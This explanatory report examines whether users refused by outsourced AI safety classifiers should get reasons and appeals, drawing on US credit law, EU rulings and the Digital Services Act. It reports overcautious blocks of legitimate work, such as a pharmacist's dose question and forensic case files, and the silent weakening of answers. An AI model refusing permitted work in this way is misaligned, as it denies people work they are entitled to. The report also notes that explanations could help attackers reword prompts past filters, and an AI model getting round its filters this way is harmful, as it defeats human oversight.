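# Rights to explanation when AI requests are refused by outsourced safety classifiers

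## How an outside classifier blocks a request, and who knows why

A safety classifier is a program that scores text going into or out of a language model for harm. Many AI products send every prompt and answer through a classifier, which often belongs to another company. If the score is high enough, the request is blocked. The user may get an error, a polite refusal or a worse answer, with no sign that a classifier was involved.

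US credit law requires lenders to tell refused applicants why, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or access. It is unclear whether users of AI products have a similar right, and which company would have to provide the reasons. Some proposals would copy the rule for lenders, and others the rule for platforms. Sceptics argue either that reasons mostly help attackers, or that audits and the freedom to switch products protect users better than individual rights would. All four positions depend on who knows what when a classifier blocks a request.

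The *deployer* is the company or institution whose AI product the user sees. An *outside classifier* is one run by a different company, the *vendor*. The *model provider* runs the language model behind the product. One firm can be both vendor and model provider. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the GPT and Claude models, also run their own classifiers on requests from other companies' products.

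In an invented example, a hospital pharmacist thinks a prescribed dose of colchicine, a gout drug, looks too high, and asks the hospital's drug-information assistant what dose would be lethal for a 50-kilogram adult. A software firm (the deployer) sells the assistant to the hospital (its customer), rents the model from a model provider and uses a vendor's filter to check the traffic. The filter blocks the question as a self-harm risk, and the pharmacist sees the message "Something went wrong."

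### From prompt to score

Requests follow much the same route whoever sells the filter. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* documents a filter that companies can buy on its own and put in front of any model. The application receives the prompt and passes it to the filter. If the filter allows the prompt, the model writes an answer, which the filter also checks before it reaches the user. The model never receives a prompt blocked at the first check, while a block at the second check withholds an answer the model has already written.

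Agents, AI systems that can act through other software, have more checkpoints. Microsoft offers four for agents built on its cloud: the user's input, the instruction the agent sends to a tool, what the tool sends back, and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview. So text the user didn't write can trigger a classifier. Anthropic warns customers in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that its checks cover stored memory, files and web search results along with the latest message. If the pharmacist's assistant had fetched a toxicology monograph, the monograph could have caused the block.

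A classifier can also miss context. According to Google Cloud, Model Armor evaluates each prompt and response separately, without tracking the conversation. Even if the pharmacist had explained the prescription one message earlier, the score would have been the same.

The score can measure how likely the text is to be harmful or how bad the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example that "The robot punched me" may be more likely to be unsafe, while "The robot slashed me up" may be more severe. The filter it describes blocks on probability alone. Google's service for business customers uses both scores by default. In a sample case from Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a developer instructs the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The harassment filter scores the answer 0.72 for probability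 and 0.31 for severity, which both count as "medium", and blocks it at the most sensitive setting. The same answer would go through at the least sensitive setting other than "off".

That setting is the *threshold*, the score above which a classifier blocks a request. Lowering it blocks more harmful requests but also causes more *false positives*, which are legitimate requests blocked by mistake.

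On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the filter sorts text into four main categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels (safe, low, medium and high). By default it blocks medium and above. Under Microsoft's published definitions, self-harm terms in a medical context count as safe, while seeking methods of self-harm that lead to death counts as high. The pharmacist's question about a lethal dose could therefore be rated safe or high, depending on whether anything in it marks the context as medical.

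In many products the deployer sets the threshold. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a service, launched in June 2026, that returns numeric scores for severity and confidence and leaves the customer to decide whether to block, pass, retry or log. Model Armor also returns a verdict that the customer's software carries out. This matters for any duty to give reasons, because the vendor produces the score but the deployer decides how to act on it. Some vendors limit the deployer's control. Microsoft lets only approved customers switch off its content filters, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes safeguards that Anthropic sets for each model and policy area.

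Deployers can also get the settings wrong. A table in Microsoft's guardrail documentation appears to have two labels reversed. The low setting, which flags the most content, is labelled "least restrictive", and the high setting, which flags only the worst content, is labelled "most restrictive".

### What a block looks like

In the simplest case, a prompt that triggers the Azure filter produces an error, HTTP 400, which is the general web code for a bad request, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. A malformed request commonly produces the same code. An application that treats all such errors alike will show the pharmacist "Something went wrong", even if nobody at the software firm decided to hide the reason.

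When Amazon's filter blocks a request, it returns a sentence that the deployer wrote in advance. In the example in AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), a question about retirement savings gets an apology for not giving fiduciary advice. Google Cloud's *Guardrails* describes three options for the builder of an agent, who can choose an exact sentence, a handover to another agent, or a reply that the model composes under instructions. A reply composed by the model can look like an ordinary answer.

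If the output check fires while an answer is appearing on the screen, the answer stops partway. Anthropic tells deployers to discard the partial text.

In *fallback*, the system sends a blocked request to another, usually less capable, model. Deployers who use Anthropic's models can switch this on, and the response then records which model answered. For about an hour afterward, Anthropic may send later messages in the same conversation straight to the substitute. Those responses lack the block of data that marks a handover, so the deployer has to check the model name or usage record to notice the switch.

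A system can also weaken an answer without telling anyone. The programmer Simon Willison recorded the outcry in June 2026 over the discovery that Anthropic was weakening answers to some requests about building AI models. The company then made the practice visible. A *silent block* is a refusal or deliberately weakened answer that the system does not disclose to the user. An ordinary error message can amount to a silent block, because it also hides the cause.

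The most lasting outcome is an *account flag*, a mark against the user instead of the request. OpenAI encourages deployers to attach a stable code, called a safety identifier, to each end user. When it finds what it considers a high-confidence violation, it blocks that code from its models, and later requests return the error "identifier blocked". OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. It currently applies these restrictions to suspicious biological or chemical activity, an area that a pharmacist's questions could plausibly touch. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes an intermediary service that forwards the code to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, whichever handles the request. Identifiers are partly protective, since without them a whole organisation can lose access because of one user's misuse. A person with a direct ChatGPT account is better placed,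 because OpenAI includes an appeal link in the email announcing a temporary suspension.

If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. A question that is blocked on Monday may therefore be answered on Tuesday only because the filter was down.

### Three arrangements

Outside classifiers reach users in three ways, and the differences affect who could explain a block.

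A deployer can buy the filter separately from the model. Model Armor works this way, and so does Amazon's filter when a customer calls it without using any of Amazon's models. The security company CrowdStrike sells a version that an employer installs in its staff's browsers, where it intercepts prompts before they reach ChatGPT or a similar site. The employer then controls the filter, and the AI company may never learn of the prompt.

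A cloud host can add its own filter to a model it rents out, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models on Azure. Other software firms then build products on these services, which can put another company between the filter and the user. For example, UiPath's *May 2026* (2026) announces a harmful-content guardrail for its customers that is powered by Microsoft's classifier.

The model provider may also run the classifier itself, and users encounter it through another company's product. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, check traffic from other companies' applications this way. A single request can pass through a purchased filter, a host's filter and the provider's own classifier.

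Users normally can't see any of the three because the signal that a block has occurred goes back to the software that made the call, usually on the deployer's server. The user has no contract with the vendor, often has no request number to quote, and may not know the vendor exists. Anthropic's products show how much visibility depends on who runs the application. In its own apps, Anthropic displays a notice when the model switches and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Companies that use the same models through its API have to set up fallback themselves and decide what to display.

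### What the deployer receives and what the user sees

Deployers get a fair amount of information about the filter's decision. According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, for each of the four main harm categories, a deployer with annotations on sees the category's name, the severity level, and whether the filter blocked the text. For attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, the deployer gets only a yes or no.

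Anthropic returns a refusal field with a category and a sentence of explanation. The category can be cyber harm, biological harm, help with competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or a general heading for everything else its usage policy covers. Both the category and the explanation can be empty, which Anthropic describes as normal and permanent. The explanation adds little to the category. In the sample response, it reads, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Still, this is an improvement. When Anthropic introduced such refusals with its Claude 4 models, it sent no message and left the wording to the deployer.

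These refusals arrive as successful responses, and Anthropic cautions that monitoring that counts only errors will miss them. A deployer can therefore block its users for weeks without noticing.

Other signals are less informative. When Google's service for business customers rejects a prompt, it gives one of three codes, two of which amount to "unspecified" and "other". Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* reports that Model Armor wrapped around a Google-hosted model omits the filter-by-filter results that a direct call to Model Armor returns.

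None of these signals shows what in the text led to the score. Amazon's word list comes closest because it returns the word that matched, while its harm classifiers give the deployer a type and a confidence level. Microsoft's and Anthropic's signals are the most detailed, but they come from a cloud host and a model provider, so a separate vendor may send more or less.

The deployer decides what the user sees. According to Google Cloud, the message depends on how the client application handles the verdict. The business software company Infor passes on a reply that keeps the text and the category in separate fields. In the sample in its *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, the text is "Blocked due to policy violation." and the category is violence. An application that displays only the text won't show the user the category.

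In two posts on Microsoft's support forum, developers quote error messages that don't tell the user which category of content triggered the filter. Marin (2026), who was building an assistant for internal documents, kept getting "An error has occurred. Error code: ContentFiltered" and a long conversation number. JDA (2026), at a forensic engineering firm, reported in *Azure AI Foundry Agent* that searches for forklift accidents failed with "ErrorBodyStreamBuffer was aborted" because the violence filter flagged factual case files.

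The developer often cannot find out much more. dw-eastwind (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, described a product search for a gas detection tube, a workplace safety instrument, that the filter blocked at medium severity in a category related to physical harm. The developer could see the category and level but had to guess that a chemical term in the product name had triggered the block, and asked whether any formal review process existed. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, had set the violence and self-harm filters to block as little as possible and still got refusals on medical appointment booking. Those refusals may have come from the model itself, since language models learn in training to decline some requests, and from the outside a model's own refusal can look exactly like a filter's canned one. These are individual complaints from people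 with a problem to solve, so they can't be used to judge how common such blocks are, but they do show what developers see when a request is refused.

Some companies are more open with users. Caffeine, which sells a tool for building apps by chat, tells its customers that third-party classifiers screen every prompt, that they sometimes block legitimate messages, and that blocked messages cost nothing. By default, CrowdStrike shows a banner when a prompt is blocked, with a request number the user can copy and give to support. The employer can rewrite the banner to include instructions for requesting an exception, or switch the popup off.

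### From notice to remedy

"Explanation" can mean several different things that a user might want. In the pharmacist's case, they would be the following.

- *Notice*: a safety filter stopped your question.
- *Category reason*: it stopped the question under the heading of self-harm.
- *Specific reason*: the phrase "lethal dose", next to a body weight and with no mention of a patient, pushed the score over the threshold.
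- *Review*: someone with the power to change the result looks at the block.
- *Remedy*: the answer arrives, an account flag comes off, money comes back, or the threshold changes so that the next pharmacist gets through.

*Recourse* is the general word for the last two steps. Each step requires more from the companies than the one before, though a user can have a later step without an earlier one. For example, a user can use CrowdStrike's request number to seek review, even though the banner gives hardly any reason for the block.

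A deployer that already receives the category, as it does on Azure, can easily give notice and a category reason. The signals described above do not contain a specific reason, so the deployer would have to guess at one, as the developer with the gas detection tube did, or the vendor would have to build something new to provide it.

Deployers and users can seek review of blocked requests informally. Microsoft directs deployers with persistent false positives to Azure Support. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* invites people to contact support when clearly benign requests fail repeatedly, and asks for the exact safety message and, if available, the request number. A user who saw "Something went wrong" has neither. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that deployers give users an easy way to report problems and have a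 human monitor the reports.

Reviewing a block also requires a record of the text. Model Armor discards the text as soon as it has scored it, unless the customer turns on logging, and Microsoft does not store prompts or answers for the purpose of content filtering. There are good privacy reasons for this, particularly in a hospital, but the vendor may have nothing to re-examine, and a review can depend on whether the deployer kept a log. Caffeine asks users who complain to describe their intent and not include the blocked message. That may be sensible for safety, but support staff must then find the text elsewhere or judge without it.

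Money is a smaller part of remedy. Anthropic charges for refusals in three of its categories even when the model has produced no output, on the ground that false positives there are few. A deployer whose request is mistakenly blocked in one of those categories therefore pays a fee without getting an answer.

In the pharmacist's case, with a separately bought filter at the input check, the knowledge is spread like this:

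| Party | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Why the question was necessary, and the words on the screen | That a filter exists |
| Hospital | The pharmacist's job and credentials, and its contract with the software firm | That a block occurred, unless someone complains or the firm shares its logs |
| Software firm | The category and level the filter returned, the threshold it chose, the error text it wrote | Who was asking and for what purpose |
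| Model provider | Nothing, because the prompt never arrived | That there was a question |
| Vendor | The prompt and the score, for as long as it keeps them, and how it built the classifier | The pharmacist's identity and job, and what the screen showed |

If the model provider's own classifier had blocked the request, the provider's row would show that it held the prompt, the score and possibly an identifier for the pharmacist, but still not the prescription. In either case, the pharmacist could show that the block was a mistake but does not know that the request was blocked. The software firm could tell the pharmacist by changing its error message, but it would learn that the question was legitimate only if the pharmacist or the hospital told it.

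## The case for explaining refusals as lenders must

US lenders have long faced a version of the pharmacist's problem. A bank may refuse a loan because of a record or score from a company the applicant has never heard of. The bank knows what it decided, the outside company knows what is in its records, and the applicant is best placed to spot an error in them. Congress gave each company a duty that matches what it knows. The bank must give the applicant its reasons and name the outside company it relied on. That company must show the applicant its file and correct any mistakes.

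Under a similar rule for AI products, a deployer that blocked a request because of an outside classifier's score would have to tell the user about the block, name the vendor and give the main reasons. The vendor would have to let the user see and dispute the information it holds. The best argument for such a rule is that people can't contest a judgement without knowing that it was made and who made it.

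Duties to explain may also change how companies behave before anyone complains. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator of consumer credit, collects arguments for the lenders' duty from court rulings and a 1976 Senate report. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal find it harder to discriminate. Applicants who learn the reason can improve their credit or, if the lender acted on "misinformation or inadequate information", correct the mistake. Congress also expected the duty to help competition. The point about inadequate information applies well to the pharmacist, because the blocked question mentioned neither a patient nor a prescription.

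### Furnishers, agencies and users

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 assigns duties to three kinds of company. A *furnisher*, such as a card company, reports facts about a person, for example a missed payment. A *consumer reporting agency* gathers these facts into a file and sells reports based on it. A *user*, such as a lender, insurer or employer, uses the report to make a decision about the person.

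Refusing a loan is an *adverse action*. If a consumer report played any part in it, the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports* obliges the lender to give the applicant:

- notice of the refusal;
- any numerical credit score it used, with some information about that score;
- the reporting agency's name, address and telephone number;
- a statement that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it;
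- notice of the right to a free copy of the report within 60 days, and of the right to dispute its accuracy or completeness with the agency.

The statement about the agency resembles a disclaimer, but it also directs applicants to the agency with questions about the facts and to the lender with questions about the decision. A lender that makes a mistake has a defence if it can show that it kept reasonable procedures for complying. Deployers that handle millions of requests would presumably want the same protection.

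When a lender refuses household credit because of information from an outsider that isn't a reporting agency, it owes the applicant much less explanation than if the information had come from one. The lender has to mention a right to ask about the information, and the applicant has 60 days to ask in writing. The lender then has to disclose only "the nature of the information", not its source. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history, where a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

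The Act also covers people who get credit on worse terms. A lender that relies on a report to offer someone materially less favourable terms than a substantial proportion of its customers get must normally disclose this and name the agency. The nearest equivalent in AI is fallback, where a deployer switches a user to a weaker model. Under a rule copied from lending, the deployer would have to tell the user about the switch.

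### Getting a mistake out of the file

A person who finds an error can dispute it with the agency free of charge. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets these steps and deadlines:

1. Within five business days, the agency passes the dispute to whoever supplied the item, with all the relevant information it has received.
2. Within 30 days, it reinvestigates, considering whatever the person has sent. It can take up to 15 days more if the person sends relevant information during that period.
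3. If the item is inaccurate or incomplete, or the agency cannot verify it, the agency deletes or corrects it and tells the furnisher.
4. Within five business days of finishing, it sends the person the result and a revised report.

The agency can drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, but it must explain why. It can restore a deleted item only if the furnisher certifies that the item is complete and accurate. A person who loses a dispute can add a short statement to the file, and later reports must note the dispute.

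The rule on unverifiable items would be demanding for a company that keeps few records. An agency can't keep a damaging entry just because nobody has proved it wrong. If the same rule applied to classifier vendors, one that had flagged an account and since deleted the prompts would have to remove the flag.

The Act also covers chains of companies. A reseller of other agencies' reports has five business days to determine whether a disputed error is its own. If it is, the reseller must fix it within 20 days of receiving the dispute. Otherwise, the reseller forwards the dispute to the agency that supplied the information, and the result comes back through the reseller. UiPath and Microsoft form a comparable chain, because UiPath's harmful-content guardrail runs on Microsoft's classifier. Under a reseller rule, a user could complain to UiPath without knowing that Microsoft was involved.

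These are the rights on paper, and how often disputes actually correct errors is a separate question.

### Specific reasons

The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see and correct the evidence, but it doesn't require the lender to explain its decision. That duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an anti-discrimination law that Congress amended in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons. The duty applies whether or not the lender used an outside party.

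Regulation B, which implements the law, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome (CFPB, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*). If the lender refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. The lender must give the principal reasons, and citing internal policy or a failure to reach the passing score is not enough. Infor's sample message, "Blocked due to policy violation", would not meet this requirement.

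A specific reason can still be very short. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. More than four reasons are unlikely to help. But each reason must be a factor that the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with "age of automobile". One acceptable method is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. A lender does not satisfy the duty by telling the applicant that a credit report contributed to the refusal, or by passing on the main factors behind a credit agency's score.

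### Whether the CFPB's circulars still stand

The CFPB issued two circulars applying this duty to algorithms. It has since withdrawn both, although the duty itself remains.

In Circular 2022-03, the Bureau stated that a lender could not use a model too complex for it to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own methods was no defence. It added that techniques for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders had to be able to check the approximation. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a consultancy's summary, notes that lenders remained responsible even if a third party supplied the model. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the Bureau's sample forms, and Jones Day's *CFPB Guidance Puts Creditors on Notice About AI-Involved Adverse Actions* (2023) explains that lenders had to go beyond the sample checklist whenever it didn't reflect the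 real reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The notice covered 67 documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The Bureau gave general reasons, chiefly a new policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It did not specifically criticize either circular, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". It also withdrew a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring, so supporters of the lending model lost guidance on scores outside credit too.

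The circulars were not binding, so withdrawing them did not change the law. In an August 2026 response to House Democrats, the National Consumer Law Center described the duty to give specific reasons as current law and called the rescinded guidance accurate (NCLC, 2026). The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three main changes listed by Financial Services Perspectives (2026) concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

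A later report, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), conflicts with this. It describes a "Circular 2026-03", issued in May 2026, that again rejects the black-box defence. The description matches the 2022 circular so closely that the number may be a mistake, and NCLC still described the guidance as rescinded three months after the supposed issue date.

Enforcement has weakened. In the withdrawal notice, the Bureau announced that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require, but noted that states and other federal agencies keep their powers. Some states are going further. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose the use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data AI used to deny a loan or a new account,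 and let them correct inaccuracies.

### When the score is the decision

A US lender has to tell the applicant that the credit reporting agency did not make the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), however, has held that producing a credit score can itself be the decision.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a credit information company. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and delete some entries. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

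The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court ruled that a score is such a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases, which met this test.

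The Court's main practical concern was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it had made no decision. The bank would have to explain but generally could not, because it lacked the information. The same gap exists between the software firm and the vendor in the pharmacist's case.

Calling the score a decision imposes duties beyond explanation. The company producing it needs a ground the GDPR allows, such as explicit consent, a contract that makes the decision necessary, or a law that authorises it. The person scored must also be able to get human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

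The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information indicating that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not properly explained the assessment, but the enforcement authority in Vienna decided that it had done enough. The customer challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which asked the CJEU what a proper explanation would be.

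An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer on each factor, and a list of other scores for comparison. The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard, and the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. For scores like this one, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

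A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. A classifier vendor could use the same procedure to show a regulator how its filter works without publishing the details.

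The judgment came more than five years after the customer first won in Austria, which is far too slow for most blocked AI requests. A blocked question also might not meet the GDPR's significance test, even though the Court applied Article 22 to a €10 contract without discussing the sum.

### Who would play the lender

The roles in credit reporting map onto AI products differently depending on who runs the classifier.

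| Role in lending | Filter bought separately | Model provider's own classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Furnisher, which supplies facts about the person | No company; the pharmacist typed the text | The software firm, if it sends an identifier for the pharmacist |
| Reporting agency, which produces the report or score | The vendor | The model provider |
| User of the report, which acts on it | The software firm | The model provider |
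| Refused applicant | The pharmacist, though the hospital holds the contract | The pharmacist, though the hospital holds the contract |

The lending model fits best when the deployer makes the decision itself. With Amazon's newer service, for example, the deployer chooses how to act on a score, much as a lender chooses a cut-off. The software firm could then truthfully tell the pharmacist that the vendor did not make the decision.

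That statement would be false if the model provider ran the classifier, set the threshold and blocked the request. The provider would then act as both credit agency and lender, and the software firm would be more like a shop that offers another company's financing. The SCHUFA reasoning fits this case better because it puts the duty to explain on the company whose score determines the outcome. But the provider may know the pharmacist only as a code, so the software firm would still have to pass on the explanation.

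The model provider has no role when a separate filter blocks the prompt, so a rule that made the provider responsible for every refusal would often apply to the wrong company.

In lending, the person who applies is the person refused, but the pharmacist uses a product that the hospital bought. A rule copied from lending would have to require notice to the person who typed the question. Otherwise, the software firm could comply by sending the hospital a monthly report.

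### A text is not a credit file

The analogy's main weakness is that a classifier usually judges a piece of text, while a credit report describes a person. A credit report may wrongly list a missed payment, but a pharmacist who was refused after asking about a lethal dose did ask about it, so there is no false entry to delete. If the vendor discards text after scoring it, there is no file to correct either.

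Supporters have a partial answer, because credit law also deals with missing information. A person can dispute an item in a credit file as incomplete. Under Regulation B, a lender that needs more information from an applicant can send a notice specifying what is missing and allow a reasonable time to supply it. The pharmacist's question resembles an incomplete application, so a message asking for the clinical context would be more useful than a right to correct records. But a filter has no obvious way to check that someone is a pharmacist, whereas a lender can check a payslip.

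Reasons are also harder to produce. A traditional credit score has named factors, such as length of residence, and the lender can see which ones lowered the applicant's score. A classifier that scores a whole passage may have no such factors. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests a way round this. Software could run the classifier again on altered versions of the question, and if the score fell below the threshold once the question mentioned a prescription, the deployer could tell the pharmacist so. Such an explanation is still an approximation and would need checking, as the CFPB warned about similar techniques in 2022. It would also show an attacker how to reword a question to get it past the classifier.

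The volume of refusals is less of an obstacle if a deployer explains only those that users ask about, as Regulation B allows lenders to do. But someone would have to keep the blocked text for as long as users could ask, which is 60 days under the credit rules. A hospital might reasonably accept fewer explanations to avoid storing its staff's questions about lethal doses.

A blocked user also usually has less at stake than a refused borrower, who may lose a house. The user can often rephrase the question and try again within a minute, so the dispute procedure is out of proportion for a single block. The duties to disclose the block and give a reason are still proportionate, because without them the user doesn't know that rephrasing might work.

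### Account flags and returns scores

Account flags are much closer to credit files, because a flag can rest on a mistake about who a person is or what they were doing. A flag is also harder to get around by rephrasing a request. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual safety identifier, while a credit reporting agency must delete an item it cannot verify. If lawmakers copied only part of the credit rules, the dispute procedure would fit account flags best.

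Even so, a flag is not necessarily a consumer report. A reporting agency supplies information to other companies, while OpenAI acts on its own record of activity linked to an identifier on its models. The Fair Credit Reporting Act sometimes regulates first-hand information less strictly. For example, its notice rule for information from affiliated companies excludes information solely about the affiliate's own dealings with the consumer. A flag would be more like a consumer report if a vendor pooled incidents from many deployers and sold those deployers a risk score for each user.

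Retailers already buy similar scores from The Retail Equation, a software company that rates the risk that a shopper's returns are fraudulent, and use them to refuse refunds. A lawsuit filed in July 2020 claimed that the cosmetics chain Sephora had refused valid returns this way, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sephora, Retail Equation Misused Customer Data, Lawsuit Alleges* (2020). In the amended complaint, *Hayden et al v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al* (2020), the shoppers argued that the company produced a consumer report along with each score, and that the defendants had violated the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

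The case did not give them a clear victory. Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims* (2022) covers a ruling that dismissed part of the suit. An undated note from CDIA, a trade association for the consumer reporting industry, says the judge found the complaint "too vague" about what data the companies collected and dismissed all claims against The Retail Equation. A dismissal for vagueness does not settle whether a returns score is a consumer report.

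Shoppers may have some of these rights anyway. Consumer Attorneys' *The Retail Equation Report Errors* states that the Act applies to the company and that shoppers can get a free copy of their return history each year. Consumer Attorneys is a law firm looking for clients, so this is weak evidence on the legal point. If it is uncertain whether the Act covers a score based on a named shopper's history, it is even less likely to cover a score for one anonymous prompt. Applying the lending model to classifiers would probably take new legislation.

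### What the pharmacist would receive

Suppose that legislation existed and the software firm had bought its filter from a separate vendor. Instead of "Something went wrong", the pharmacist would see something like this:

> We did not answer your question because a safety filter rated it as a possible request for self-harm methods. The main reasons were the words "lethal dose", the mention of a body weight and the lack of clinical context. The rating came from [vendor's name and contact details]. The vendor did not decide to block your question and cannot tell you why we did. You have 60 days to ask the vendor for a free copy of any information it holds about you, and you can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete.

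The pharmacist could act on the first two sentences immediately by adding the prescription and asking again. The rest would be of little use that day. A request to the vendor might turn up nothing, and even if the vendor had kept the question, it would have 30 days to investigate a dispute. The patient can't wait that long for a dose check.

The later steps would matter if the block had also led to a flag on the pharmacist's account. The vendor would then have to show what it had recorded, consider evidence from the hospital that the questions were part of the pharmacist's job, and remove the flag if it could not verify the grounds.

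## The case for reasons and appeals as on social media

A blocked question rarely harms anyone as much as a refused loan, but the rules for social media do not depend on the size of the harm. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must give users reasons for removing their posts, even if the posts earned them nothing, because removal restricts what they can say.

Applied to AI products, the argument is that a block restricts what a person can say or learn. A company that decides which questions get answered has power over what its users can find out. It should therefore publish its blocking rules, give a short reason for each block, and have someone review the block if the user objects. On this view, the company owes the pharmacist all of this even if no patient is waiting for a dose check.

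A published rule also lets users object to the rule itself. The pharmacist might accept that a filter correctly applied a ban on questions about lethal doses but still think the ban makes no sense in a hospital product. Since the same classifier and threshold usually serve many users, one successful complaint could also get the next pharmacist's question through.

### The Santa Clara Principles

Campaigners made these demands of social media companies before the DSA existed. In 2018, a group of human rights organisations, advocates and academics published the Santa Clara Principles in response to what they saw as increasingly aggressive moderation of users' posts. They wanted "meaningful due process" for people whose speech companies restricted.

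The Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation* lists the group's demands. Companies should publish the number of posts they remove and accounts they suspend, tell all users what is prohibited, and give affected users the reason for any action against them. They should also provide what the Santa Clara Principles website calls a robust appeals process.

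The principles are recommendations, which their drafters called minimum standards. They carry over to AI products fairly easily. A deployer could publish how many prompts it blocked in each category, which would help a user judge whether a block was a rare accident or something that happens to every pharmacist. But the drafters had posts and accounts in mind. Removing a post also deprives its audience, while blocking a prompt mainly deprives the person who wrote it.

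### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA made similar demands legally binding, but different parts of it apply to different services. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, covers *intermediary services*, which carry or store information provided by others. Some only transmit it or keep temporary copies. A *hosting service* stores information provided by its users, at their request. An *online platform* is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public. An *online search engine* is an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites.

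| Article | What the company must do | Which services |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Give users a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools | All intermediary services |
| 14 | Set out its restrictions in its terms and apply them fairly | All intermediary services |
| 15 | Report on its moderation every year | All intermediary services except micro and small companies |
| 17 | Send affected users a statement of reasons | Hosting services |
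| 20 | Run an internal complaints system | Online platforms except micro and small companies |
| 21 | Accept that users can take disputes to an outside body | Online platforms except micro and small companies |

The exemptions for small companies do not apply to very large platforms.

Article 14 requires a company's terms to describe, in plain language, any restrictions on what users may provide and the tools the company uses to enforce them, including algorithms and human review. The company must apply the restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' freedom of expression. Article 15 requires the annual report to include indicators of the accuracy of automated tools and their possible rate of error, a duty that would be valuable for classifiers.

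Article 17 deals with the reason. When a hosting service restricts someone because their information is illegal or breaks its terms, the statement it sends must contain:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies;
- the facts the company relied on, and whether it acted on someone's report or on its own initiative;
- whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision;
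- the law or contract term it applied, and why the content breaks it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The explanation must be as precise as reasonably possible and good enough for the user to use the available remedies. The company must send it by the time the restriction starts. The company doesn't have to explain if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive high-volume advertising.

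Article 20 gives platform users at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. If the complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which cannot be fully automated. The first decision can still be fully automatic, which is a sensible compromise where a filter handles millions of requests. Article 21 also lets users choose a certified dispute body outside the company.

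The DSA requires more information about the rule than credit law does, but less about the outside supplier. Article 17's list does not require a service to name its classifier's vendor, whereas a lender must name its credit agency.

### An account restricted without notice

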